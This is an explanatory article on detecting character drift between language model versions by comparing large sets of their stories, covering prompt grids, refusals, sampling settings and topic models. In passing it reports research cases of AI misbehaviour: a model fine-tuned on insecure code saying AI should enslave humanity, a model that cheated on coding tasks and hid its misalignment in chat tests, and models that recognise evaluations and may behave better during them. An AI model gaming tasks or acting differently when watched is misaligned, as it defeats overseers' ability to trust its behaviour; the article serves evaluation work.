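# Measuring drift in a language model's character from large collections of its stories

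## What the method measures and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers often replace their models, and a new version can behave differently from the old one in ways nobody intended. One way to look for such changes is to have both versions write many stories, then compare the stories using methods that literary scholars developed for studying thousands of books at once.

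A developer might have two versions of a model, the one in service and its planned replacement, and 5,000 short stories that each version wrote in answer to the same request. The developer wants to know whether the replacement's character differs, for instance whether it accepts correction less readily or flatters users more. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) describes a comparable collection of 20,000 stories totaling 12.8 million words. At that average length, the developer's 10,000 stories would total about 6.4 million words, too many to read in practice. Software therefore scores each story on narrative features, which are properties such as its genre, how its conflict ends or how often it jumps in time, and the developer compares the two versions' scores. The stories, with a record of each one's model version, prompt, sampling settings and date, make up a story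 corpus. Researchers have studied every part of this procedure, but apparently nobody has yet published a complete run.

### Training, and why one request gives many stories

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, a program runs billions of documents through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The training data for OLMo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, is public. Hamilton and Mimno report that its pretraining collection has about 3.89 billion documents, 33 million of them marked as literature.

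Everything after that is post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, they use pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better, and adjust the parameters to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader (a person, another model or a checking program) scores them, and developers adjust the parameters to favour answers that scored well. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and two checkpoints can serve as the two versions in the example. OLMo 3's post-training includes 68,674 stories in the fine-tuning examples, 6,876 in the preference data and 3,408 in the reinforcement learning data.

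A language model uses the same parameters for every task, so training aimed at one kind of output can change another. This gives some reason to hope that a change in how a model treats its users would also affect its fiction. It also makes the fiction harder to interpret, because training that changed only the model's prose style would affect it too.

To write a story, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. One prompt can therefore produce many stories. If an early draw produces "Mara" in one run and "Elias" in another, the rest of the story can differ too. The 5,000 stories are a sample of all the stories the version could have written. Stories sampled this way can still be surprisingly similar. Hamilton and Mimno sent five short requests, such as "Write a story",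 1,000 times each to four models, and 51.2% of the results contained the word "lighthouse".

### Character, disposition and drift

Model character means the set of stable traits and values that a language model shows across situations. It is distinct from a fictional character, such as Elias the lighthouse keeper. The definition doesn't require the model to have an inner life. In *The marionette theater of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood makes a similar point about AI agents that post on social media, which he compares to puppets: "the role is what matters, not the inner life behind it."

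The narrower term "disposition" means a tendency to behave in a particular way under given conditions, such as accepting correction when an operator steps in. Because the conditions are part of the definition, a model can have a disposition that most situations never bring out, just as sugar is soluble even when dry. Disposition drift is a change in a disposition between two versions or training stages of a model. This usage follows Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), except that Kaplan uses the singular "disposition" for all of a model's stable tendencies together.

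Drift of this kind does happen. In one case Kaplan reviews, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure computer code, and it then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training using only harmless data. The changes can be rare as well as serious. When Dickson repeated the insecure-code training on nine open models, 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% without it. Nobody knows whether stories would show the change at the same rate, but if they did, one of the developer's two sets would contain about 34 affected stories and the other three or four.

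Almost the same name is used for a different phenomenon, in which a model's behaviour changes during a long session. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied the state of long sessions in which AI agents wrote code, asked each copy short unrelated questions, and then discarded it so that the questions could not affect the session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. A model that claimed no favourite programming language after the filler might name Python after the real session. Of 23 models, 17 lost at least 0.30 points on a 0-to-3 scale for keeping to the usual assistant manner, often by the first point measured. The models' parameters stayed fixed throughout, and only the text before the questions varied.

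Developers also measure drift within a conversation. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model), "character drift" means the loss of desirable traits during very long interactions. This drift can distort a comparison of two versions, so the developer has to collect every story in a fresh conversation with the same text before the request. Otherwise, a difference in the preceding text could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

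### Distant reading

The tools for comparing the two sets come from computational literary studies, which applies statistics and machine learning to large collections of literature. Its best-known idea is distant reading, a phrase the Italian literary historian Franco Moretti coined in his essay *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000) as a counterpart to close reading, the slow interpretation of individual passages. Moretti argued that close reading suits a small canon, which excludes nearly all published literature. He first proposed that scholars build a picture of world literature from other scholars' findings, which required no computer. Counting and statistical modelling soon became central to the practice, though some researchers had been counting words in novels and plays long before the phrase existed.

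Distant readers look for patterns that no single book shows, such as the rise and decline of a genre or the spread of a literary device from one writer to the next. In *The Slaughterhouse of Literature*, also from 2000, Moretti traced the use of clues in detective stories by Arthur Conan Doyle and his rivals to ask why readers remembered Doyle and forgot the others. Two versions of a language model are a little like two decades of a genre, and the same statistics apply. But a historian of the detective story compares many authors to draw conclusions about the form, while a developer compares what is in effect one author at two dates to draw a conclusion about that author.

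Researchers in the field also struggle to connect a score to what it is supposed to measure. In an earlier blog post on predicting plots, Underwood writes that distant reading has taught us a lot about the history of fiction but very little about why people keep turning pages. Scholars usually measure surprise by how much a story's wording changes from start to finish, but nobody knows how closely that matches what a reader feels. Underwood had a language model predict roughly the next 900 words of a novel, then predicted the same passages himself. Across 51 passages from two novels, his errors and the model's were correlated, but only loosely (0.41).

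### Four links from stories to conduct

To get from 10,000 stories to a verdict on the new version, the developer needs four things to be true:

1. The stories of the two versions differ on some narrative feature.
2. The difference is larger than noise.
3. The difference reflects a disposition, and not only prose style or vocabulary picked up in training.
4. The disposition shows in conduct outside fiction.

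In an invented example, a fictional character accepts correction from someone in authority in 12% of the old version's stories and 9% of the new version's.

Finding such a gap depends on the features and on the prompt. Research on genre, on fictional characters and their relations, and on the shape of plots bears on whether software can score these features reliably. The prompt may matter just as much. Hamilton and Mimno studied stories from models by four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute), and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of the same 11 words, with little difference between the models. If models from separate companies write so much alike when asked for "a story", one company's model could probably change a good deal and still write about lighthouse keepers. Finding no difference between its stories would then be weak evidence that the model had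 not changed.

A difference of three percentage points between two sets of 5,000 stories is about five standard errors, far more than sampling chance would produce, provided that the stories are independent and the scoring software errs equally on both sets. These conditions need checking, because an unchanged model does not always give the same output. In a comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Kaplan cites, Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that a single version gave different answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. The evidence on noise comes from null tests, which compare two independent samples from one unchanged model and should show no drift. Kaplan's calibrated instrument for question-and-answer tests is built around a null test.

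If the gap survives that, it might still mean only that the new version writes fewer stories about masters and apprentices, so its characters have fewer occasions to accept correction. Hamilton and Mimno give good reason to worry about this kind of explanation. The name "Elias" occurs 2,428 times per million words in their generated stories, 52.7 times in the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data and 2.7 times in contemporary novels. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, under 4%, contain any of the 11 words. The cause of the amplification is unknown, though Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, and towards whatever is left. Whatever the cause, a small change in the training data might change which characters appear in a model's fiction without changing how the model treats anyone.

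Anthropic ran into the same ambiguity in a setting close to fiction. For the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, it let instances of each model talk to one another freely in 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of Claude Opus 4.6's or Mythos Preview's. The difference is well beyond noise, but Anthropic still calls it unclear when such patterns amount to personalities and when they are "trained stylistic tendencies." Comparing checkpoints from successive training stages could help separate the two. So could internal readings, which measure a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

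The step from fiction to conduct has the least support from ordinary experience, since gentle people write murder mysteries. It resembles the assumption behind projective tests, in which psychologists infer people's traits from the stories they tell about a picture. Evidence that story scores move together with behaviour on real tasks would support it. They may not, since even a model's plain answers can fail to match its behaviour. Kaplan summarises a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model became misaligned after it learned to cheat on coding tasks. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made its answers in chat tests look fine, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

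### Why use stories at all

Stories are useful partly because anyone who can send a prompt can collect them. Internal readings are sensitive, but as Kaplan points out, they require a model's activations, which outside evaluators of closed models and ordinary customers don't have. Once a developer withdraws a version, nobody outside can prompt it again, but the stories already collected can still be scored with methods developed later.

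Another reason to measure character through stories is that models are getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5 card that the model speculates aloud about being evaluated more often than Mythos Preview did. For the same card, the UK AI Security Institute gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation. Mythos 5 picked out the real one 84% of the time, compared with 60% for the older Claude Opus 4.7. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. A request for a story looks less like a test than a question such as "Would you accept being shut down?", because people ask chatbots for stories every day.

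The argument is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether models interpret story requests as tests less often than they do direct questions. Kaplan's results suggest the gain could be modest. In two small open models, the questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the rest, although Kaplan does not rule out an effect.

### Model-written fiction in the 2026 system cards

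Anthropic currently scores character with an automated audit. For Mythos 5, Mythos 5 itself and a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 acted as investigators in about 2,900 sessions based on about 1,450 scenario descriptions, and a judge model scored each transcript on several dozen dimensions. Nine of these concern character, including warmth, intellectual depth and "creative mastery", which rates the quality of creative work, not what happens in it. The Mythos 5 system card has no heading for model-written fiction in its table of contents, and neither does Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which reviews the November card for what was new, lists no topic on fiction either.

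The nearest thing to a large-scale study is a test in the Mythos Preview card, which began as a joke that users play on chatbots. Testers sent the model "hi" over and over. After about seven replies that expressed puzzlement, the model would settle into a playful routine, often a serial story that ran for dozens of turns, with a cast of animals and a climax timed for a round-numbered turn. Anthropic notes that these stories often touch on loneliness or a wish to be heard, and that some of their mysterious figures seem to represent the user, the model or both.

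These stories are weak evidence of a disposition in the model. Anthropic writes that it studied the responses "at scale" but gives no count, and Mythos Preview wrote some of the published summaries itself. For earlier models we have only one-off anecdotes, so we can't compare versions. The stories also came from long and very odd conversations, and drift within them could explain much of the stories' tone. Anthropic presents the whole chapter as illustrative and asks readers not to weigh it for or against the formal evaluations.

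## How the story corpus is generated

A developer who wants stories that are easier to compare than Anthropic's "hi" stories has to decide beforehand what to ask for, which settings to use and what to save. Each choice affects which differences the stories can show.

### Four ways to ask for a story

The simplest design is to send a bare request such as "Write a story" many times. The model has to supply everything else, so the stories show its defaults. Rettberg and Wigers (2025) came close to this design in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, and varied only the nationality in the prompt ("Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story"). Most of the stories had the same plot, in which someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reviving a tradition or organising a community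 event.

Defaults as narrow as these, or as Hamilton and Mimno's lighthouse keepers, give many dispositions little chance to appear. Short prompts are also sensitive to small changes in wording. When Rettberg and Wigers dropped the word "potential", most of the French, German and Indonesian stories were written in those languages, while the Norwegian ones stayed in English. A developer who made small edits to the prompt between two versions could easily create a difference larger than any drift.

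Prompting models without naming a topic or a task is a poor way to collect stories. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, collected 256,000 texts from 16 models this way. They started the models off with a word like "Actually," or a lone full stop, and removed the markup that indicates a model is answering a user, as Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) explains. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming or mathematics more than half the time, and only 9.1% of the output of Meta's Llama models was literary.

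Another design gives the same prompt to several models and to people. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, D K and Hatzel (2026) sent 10 models, twice each, 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post premises and others reply with stories. For each story, software judged which of two others had the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same source as the original, the software picked it 30.8% of the time for human writers and 80% to 90% of the time for most models. A developer can tell whether a model has changed without the human stories, but they help show how large the change is, because a difference between two versions could be well beyond noise and still tiny compared with the difference between two people. In a variant from *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), a model summarises a prize-winning human story in under 20 words,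 then uses that premise to write its own story of about the same length as the original.

Researchers can also cut a human text at a fixed point and have the model continue it. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, gave 13 models the first 500 words of 500 English texts and 676 Czech ones, and kept the rest of each text for comparison. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, cut each story at four points to compare training stages. When researchers compare two versions of a model this way, both start from the same scene, characters and conflict. However, the model may imitate the human author, and Milička and colleagues explicitly asked their models to keep the same manner and style. A version that is better at imitation could show less of its own tendencies.

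Continuation suits base models, which have had no post-training. D K and Hatzel had to leave out their base model because it did not write coherent stories from a prompt. But a base model needs only the text, while an assistant also needs an instruction to continue it. Milička and colleagues found that without one, assistants tended to analyse or summarise the passage. Comparing a base model with an assistant therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the instruction.

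The fourth design is a grid, which combines every option for one element of the prompt with every option for the others. The developer can compare stories whose prompts differ in only one element. A grid also avoids relying on a single prompt that may be unrepresentative. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) had 12 models list uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, and the choice of model explained 41%. Another 12% came from particular prompts working better with particular models, and repeated sampling accounted for the rest. If stories behave like lists of ideas, a gap between two model versions on one prompt could shrink or reverse on another.

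### How people ask for stories

Few people who want fiction from a chatbot seem to type "Write a story". Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat in *AI Fiction in the Wild*. The Allen Institute for AI collected this public dataset by offering free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the chats. A language model classified 34% of the conversations as involving fiction. Heavy users inflate that figure, because 2% of the people who asked for fiction account for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. With one conversation per user, the share falls to 7.1%.

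The median opening prompt in these fiction conversations was 103 words long. One user requested dozens of versions of a time-travel story over a couple of weeks, specifying the characters' names and jobs, the murderer, and the purchase of a scarf. About half of the fiction conversations were fan fiction, and 27% were sexually explicit. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found a similar median of 114 words in 275,635 story prompts from a larger release of WildChat, though they had discarded prompts under 20 words.

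WildChat is not a representative sample. Its chatbots ran on a site for machine-learning developers and required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the limits on explicit content. The conversations that Gupta and colleagues studied also end in May 2024. Still, they have a good case for criticising researchers who judge models' fiction by short, generic prompts.

How much the criticism matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer who wants to predict what users will read needs prompts like the ones users write. But a detailed prompt can be worse than a bare one for finding a disposition, because the model can't choose the ending if the user dictates it. A sensible compromise would be to specify nearly everything except the decision of interest. For example, the prompt could describe an apprentice, a master and a botched repair, but leave open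 how the apprentice responds to being corrected.

Deshmukh and colleagues offer a way to produce realistic variants of such a prompt. They sorted about 166,000 edits that users made to their own story prompts by what changed, such as the plot, a character's name or the setting. They then had a model make edits of the same kinds. These were closer to real users' edits than the ones a model made when asked simply for varied small changes. A developer could build a grid from edits like these.

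### Two grids: AI Sydney and CroCoSyn

In *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, Milička and Bednářová (2026) built the AI Sydney corpus, the grid most relevant to model character, around the chatbot persona Sydney. Sydney appeared in Microsoft's Bing search engine in early 2023 and became famous for its seeming sincerity and unusual attitude to people. Microsoft soon changed the system, but Sydney's conversations and commentary on them entered the training data of later models, which can now imitate the persona.

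The corpus combines 12 models, 3 personas, 6 topics and 21 pairs of animals, for 4,536 fables and about 6 million words. In every prompt, a parent asks for "a very long fairy tale" about two animals that is secretly a metaphor for something. The topics are:

- anything the model thinks is important for the child
- "your situation"
- the coexistence of humans and AI
- the same coexistence with AI named first
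- the ideal relationship between two AIs
- the ideal relationship between two humans

Milička and Bednářová included "your situation" so that the persona could talk about itself without setting off safeguards. They set the persona through the system prompt, which comes before the user's message and is normally hidden from users. The default persona has no system prompt. "Classic Sydney" gets the long original Bing prompt, which forbids it from revealing the name Sydney, and "Memetic Sydney" gets only the sentence "You are Sydney".

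The animals vary the stories in a controlled way. Seven species, including octopus and hedgehog, make 21 pairs, and every combination of model, persona and topic gets all 21. This matters because Milička and Bednářová noticed that if a fable has an octopus, the AI tends to be the octopus. If one version's stories happened to include more octopuses, its AI characters might differ for that reason alone.

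The topics also provide a control. If a new version's fables about AI and humans became more submissive, the developer could check whether its fables about two humans changed in the same way. A similar change would suggest gentler storytelling in general, while a change in only the AI fables would be better evidence that the model portrays AI differently. But asking for a metaphor of "your situation" is close to asking the model about itself directly, so it loses some of the indirectness that makes stories attractive.

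A grid of personas and topics leaves few stories for each combination. Each model wrote 378 fables, but only 21 for any one persona and topic. For a feature that appears in about half the fables, two versions would have to differ by about 31 percentage points within one combination to be two standard errors apart. Across all 378 fables, a difference of about 7 points would be enough.

Escouflaire (2026), in *CroCoSyn*, took the approach further, with 25,920 film synopses in English and French by two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B. The grid has ten elements:

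| Element | Options |
|---|---|
| Language | 2 |
| Model | 2 |
| Temperature | 2 |
| Genre | 5 |
| Requested length | 2 |
| Writer's nationality | 2 |
| Writer's gender | 3 |
| Protagonist's gender | 3 |
| Period | 3 |
| Adjective, such as "good" or "dark" | 6 |

The options combine in 25,920 ways, with one synopsis for each combination. A difference between two individual synopses means little, because a second sample might have come out differently, but both models responded to the same set of prompts, producing 12,960 synopses each. Even the writer's gender, specified in a word or so of the system prompt, affected the vocabulary. "Deadly" and "underworld" were more typical when the prompt described a male writer, and "mother" and "secret" when it described a female one.

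### Refusals are missing data

Some of the 4,536 fables are missing because models refused to write them. When asked to write as Classic Sydney, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 of 126 prompts and GPT-4o refused 25. Classic Sydney's "situation" fables caused problems for every model, so the missing stories are concentrated among the ones a developer would most want to read.

Missing stories can look like drift. In a hypothetical example, two versions of a model each receive 100 prompts for fables about AI and humans. If they answered every prompt, each would write 20 fables in which the AI resists its humans. The old version writes all 100 fables. The new one refuses 15 of the prompts that would have led to resistance, so resistance appears in only 5 of its 85 fables, or 6%. The new version's AI characters seem much more docile, although the only change is in which stories the model agrees to write.

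A higher refusal rate is itself a change in behaviour, and the developer should report it separately. To see whether the stories changed as well, the developer can calculate the new version's rate of resistance under two assumptions about the 15 missing stories. If none of them would have contained resistance, the rate is 5%, and if all of them would have, it is 20%, the same as before. The developer can't tell from the data which is correct. Comparing only the prompts that both versions answered removes the mismatch, but it leaves out the subjects that one version avoids.

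The developer has to decide what counts as a refusal, because a model can object and still write the story. Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the fable anyway. The developer also needs a fixed rule for retries, because refusals are partly random. Deshmukh and colleagues found that when WildChat users sent a refused sensitive prompt again, it succeeded about 36% of the time for the average user. If the developer retries one version's refusals more times than the other's, the two sets of stories will differ for that reason.

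### Settings to hold fixed

One setting in the software that generates the text is temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines it, the software raises each token's probability p to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model is naming a keeper and gives "Elias" a probability of 60%, "Mara" 30% and "Tom" 10%. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "Elias" approaches 100%.

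The effect of temperature depends on the model and the feature measured. In D K and Hatzel's test of OLMo 3 checkpoints, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the similarity score of the fine-tuned checkpoint's stories from 99.2% to 76.9%. It hardly affected the checkpoints after preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, so the measured gap between training stages depends on the temperature. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that temperatures between 0 and 1 had no systematic effect on style. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), higher temperatures slightly increased the variety of names, style and tone but left the variety of genres about the same.

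Haase and colleagues argue for using each provider's default settings, because the same temperature affects models differently and because users get the defaults. For a similar reason, Escouflaire set the "high" temperature to 0.8 for Llama and 1.0 for Mistral. To compare two versions of one model, I would explicitly set the same temperature for both, since a provider could change the default along with the model. If the defaults do differ, a second set of stories generated at each version's default would show what users will notice.

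The system prompt needs the same treatment, as the examples of Sydney and the male and female screenwriters show. This is a reason to avoid consumer apps, which add their own system prompts. Milička and Bednářová complain that many researchers studying "ChatGPT-4" confuse a model with the product built on it and can't say which instructions the model received.

The prompt requests a story length, and a hard cap limits the number of tokens. AI Sydney set the cap at 4,096 tokens (about 3,200 words) for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and at 20,000 tokens for newer models. If the cap cuts off the endings of one model version's stories more often than the other's, any feature that depends on the ending, such as how the conflict resolves, will seem to change.

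Many recent models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. In Haase and colleagues' test, the reasoning variant of one Qwen model produced 38% fewer ideas than the ordinary variant, though slightly more original ones. In AI Sydney, GPT-5 could reason without limit while a Gemini model was limited to 125 tokens of reasoning, so a difference between their fables might come from the difference in limits. Turning reasoning off may not stop it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its open-ended answers with the feature disabled. The developer should therefore check the output for reasoning as well as checking the setting.

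### What can be regenerated later

A random seed is the number from which software starts its random draws. The same model, settings and seed should produce the same story. Milička and Bednářová used the seed 42 for OpenAI's models, but the other providers offered no option to set one. Haase and colleagues note that parallel hardware and the way providers batch requests can change the output even at a temperature of zero.

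To measure drift, the developer doesn't need to reproduce the same 5,000 stories. A fresh sample generated under the same conditions is enough, but the model must not have changed. A dated name such as gpt-4-0613 identifies one release, whereas OpenAI frequently updated the model behind the undated name GPT-4o, according to Milička and colleagues. Rettberg and Wigers also used an undated name. They generated their national stories in January 2025 and the 50 stories without a nationality about five weeks later. An unannounced update in between would have looked like an effect of nationality, a risk readers can see only because Rettberg and Wigers published the dates.

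Providers also withdraw models. Milička and colleagues were too late to collect texts from the original GPT-3, which they think is probably lost forever, but they collected texts from GPT-4.5 before OpenAI retired the preview. They mostly leave models with downloadable weights for later, because anyone with a copy can run them again. Rerunning a model this way requires the exact file and the numerical precision at which it originally ran.

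Even careful researchers make mistakes in their records. The article on AI Sydney counts 12 models but lists 11, and gives the one it calls Gemini 2.5 Pro the identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, perhaps because two entries ran together. It is safer to save the details with each story as the software generates it. At a minimum, each record should contain:

| What to save | Why |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, provider, date and time | Names can stay the same while models change |
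| For downloadable models, the weights file and numerical precision | Another copy may behave differently |
| Complete system prompt, user prompt and any earlier messages | One word can change the language of a story |
| Position in the grid, such as persona, topic and animals | Comparisons need matching prompts |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and seed | Defaults can change without notice |
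| Requested length, token cap and reason the text stopped | A cap can remove the ending |
| Reasoning setting and any visible reasoning | Disabled reasoning may continue |
| Attempt number and outcome, including refusals and errors | Missing stories can imitate drift |
| Unedited output and a list of anything removed in cleaning | Cleaning can hide a partial refusal |

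## Topic models and genre

The developer can first compare what the two versions' saved stories are about. Literary scholars usually make such comparisons with a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of groups of words that tend to occur together.

### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). It starts from an imaginary recipe for writing a collection of texts. In a later version by Blei and Lafferty, the recipe has three steps (read "~" as "drawn at random from"):

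1. For each topic k, draw a probability for every word in the vocabulary: βₖ ~ Dirichlet(η).
2. For each story, draw the share of each topic: θ ~ Dirichlet(α).
3. For each word in the story, draw a topic, z ~ Multinomial(θ). If z = k, draw the word from topic k: w ~ Multinomial(βₖ).

A topic and a set of shares are both lists of numbers that add up to 1, and a Dirichlet distribution produces such lists. The settings α and η control how evenly those numbers spread out. The researcher chooses the number of topics in advance.

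Nobody writes stories this way, and the recipe ignores word order. The software applies it in reverse, starting with only the words and searching for the topics and shares that would make those words most probable.

Suppose there are three topics and a vocabulary of six words:

| Word | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| storm | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| lamp | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
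| clock | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| master | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| refuse | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

In a model with three topics, the probability of a word w in a story is p(w) = θ₁β₁(w) + θ₂β₂(w) + θ₃β₃(w), where θₖ is topic k's share of the story and βₖ(w) is the probability of w in topic k. If the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the probability of "lamp" in the three topics is 0.2, 0.1 and 0, then the probability that any given word in the story is "lamp" is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.13.

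In practice, the shares are unknown. Say the story has 10 words after the software removes common ones such as "the": "lighthouse" three times, "clock" and "master" twice each, and "storm", "lamp" and "refuse" once each. The software can start with three equal shares. All three uses of "lighthouse" must come from topic 1. "Master" has a probability of 0.3 in topic 2 and 0.4 in topic 3, so each use counts as 0.43 of a word for topic 2 and 0.57 for topic 3. Over the whole story, topic 1 gets 4.4 words, topic 2 gets 3.2 and topic 3 gets 2.4, so the new estimates are 44%, 32% and 24%. The software divides the words again using these estimates, and repeats the process until the shares settle at about 46%, 34% and 20%.

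The topics are unknown too, so the software starts with rough guesses and improves them in the same way. After dividing up the words of every story among the topics, it sets the probability of "lamp" in topic 2 to the number of "lamps" credited to topic 2, divided by all the words credited to topic 2. Then it returns to the stories and divides up their words again. This example leaves out the effects of α and η. Blei and colleagues also alternate between stories and topics, but they approximate the shares because the exact calculation is intractable.

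The resulting topics group words that often occur in the same texts. In *Topic Modeling and Digital Humanities*, Blei explains this as a compromise between two goals. LDA fits best when each topic concentrates on a few words and each text on a few topics, but a text needs more topics when they are narrower.

### One topic model for both versions

The developer compares the versions by averaging each topic's share over each version's 5,000 stories. Topic 2 might average 20% in the old version's stories and 26% in the new one's. This comparison makes sense only if topic 2 is the same list of word probabilities for both versions. As Blei emphasises, each text in LDA gets its own shares, but the topics are common to the whole collection.

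The developer should pool all 10,000 stories and fit one topic model, without giving the software the version labels. If each version had its own model, one might group "clock" with "master" and the other "clock" with "lamp", so a gap in the share of "the clock topic" would mix a change in the stories with a change in the topic's definition. Separately fitted models can disagree even about the same texts, as Goldstone and Underwood found with a journal of literary scholarship in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us About the History of Literary Scholarship?*

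Another option is to fit the topics to the old version's stories alone and then estimate their shares in the new version's stories. This is convenient if a third version is added later, because the earlier scores stay the same. But if the new version writes about a subject the old one never did, there is no topic for that subject, and the topic model spreads its words across topics that fit them badly.

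Pooling can hide a change in what a topic covers, as the historian Benjamin Schmidt shows in *Words Alone*. Schmidt fitted 125 topics to about 3,500 articles from the same journal, then split each topic's words into an earlier and a later half. One topic, whose top words were "grant", "state" and "twain", was mostly about land-grant universities before 1959, with "BS" as its third most common word. After 1959, it was mostly about Mark Twain, and "BS" had dropped to 115th. Schmidt chose this as one of the worst cases, from a topic model with default settings, but other topics had the same problem. Two versions of a language model could likewise devote equal shares to a topic but use it for quite different stories. Listing each topic's top words separately for each version would reveal this.

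Names of fictional characters can make drift look larger than it is. If the old version of the model calls its lighthouse keepers Elias and the new one calls them Mara, LDA could produce a separate lighthouse topic for each name. The topic shares would then change a lot even though only the name had changed. Removing names before fitting avoids the problem.

### How topics get their names

LDA produces numbered lists of words, and somebody has to name them. Gillings and Hardie (2022), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, describe the usual method as "eyeballing" the top words. Blei and colleagues did much the same in 2003 with a 100-topic model of news articles. They named one topic "Education", although its top 15 words include "Haiti" and the surnames of two Haitian leaders, Manigat and Namphy. In a footnote, they make "no epistemological claims" for topics beyond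 their use in representing word probabilities.

Schmidt showed that a topic's top words can hide part of what it contains. He ran LDA on the logbooks of 19th-century ships, treating each voyage as a text and each position as a word, so that he could draw the topics on a map. One topic combined whaling from Hawaii with the shipping route between the American east coast and England. Seven of its ten most common positions were on the Atlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds, so a label based on those ten would have been "transatlantic shipping". Schmidt acknowledges that LDA works better on language than on ships, but a mistake like this is much harder to notice in a list of words than on a map.

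Topic labels also depend on who is reading. Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, asked 36 people to label topics and explain their choices. Participants tended to pick out a few prominent words and build an interpretation around them. For a topic about locks and threads in software, one participant remembered a university course and wrote "Operating Systems", while another gave a label about databases. One participant, thinking of the later war, labelled a topic from US Senate speeches of 2015 to 2017 "Ukraine and Russian Conflict". Participants also rated each topic on questions such as how easy it was to label, and their agreement was only poor or moderate for 8 of the 15 topics.

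Figurative language makes topics in fiction harder to label. Hingmire and colleagues discuss a topic from a collection of poems whose top words are "night", "light", "moon" and "stars". Labeling it "celestial phenomena" would be a mistake, because poets often use these words to write about something else. The same could easily be true of model-written stories.

LDA ignores word order, so it gives the same result for "the apprentice refused the master" and "the master refused the apprentice". Suppose a topic's top words are "order", "guard", "gate", "refuse", "captain" and "night", and the developer calls it "rebellion". Its share of the new version's stories could rise because more characters defy orders, because more rebellions fail, or because more captains refuse bribes. A rise alone therefore wouldn't show that the model's attitude to authority had changed. Similarly, a topic with "grave",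 "letter", "winter" and "mother" could be called "loss" even if most of its stories end in a reunion.

Researchers now often have a language model write the labels. *Using LLM-Based Approaches to Enhance and Automate Topic Labeling* (Khandelwal, 2025) gives the model summaries of texts as well as keywords. For *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026), two people independently checked a model's labels against each topic's keywords, then met to settle disagreements. This catches labels that don't fit the keywords, but it doesn't show whether the keywords represent the texts accurately. To check the "rebellion" label, the developer would need someone to read a random sample of stories with a high share of the topic, without knowing which version wrote them, then count the stories that contain a rebellion and note how each rebellion ends. Until then, it is safer to call the topic by its top words.

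### Genre classifiers

A genre classifier uses genres chosen in advance. Someone labels example texts as mysteries, westerns and so on, and software learns to predict the label of a new text. The developer can then compare the percentage of stories in each genre across versions of the model.

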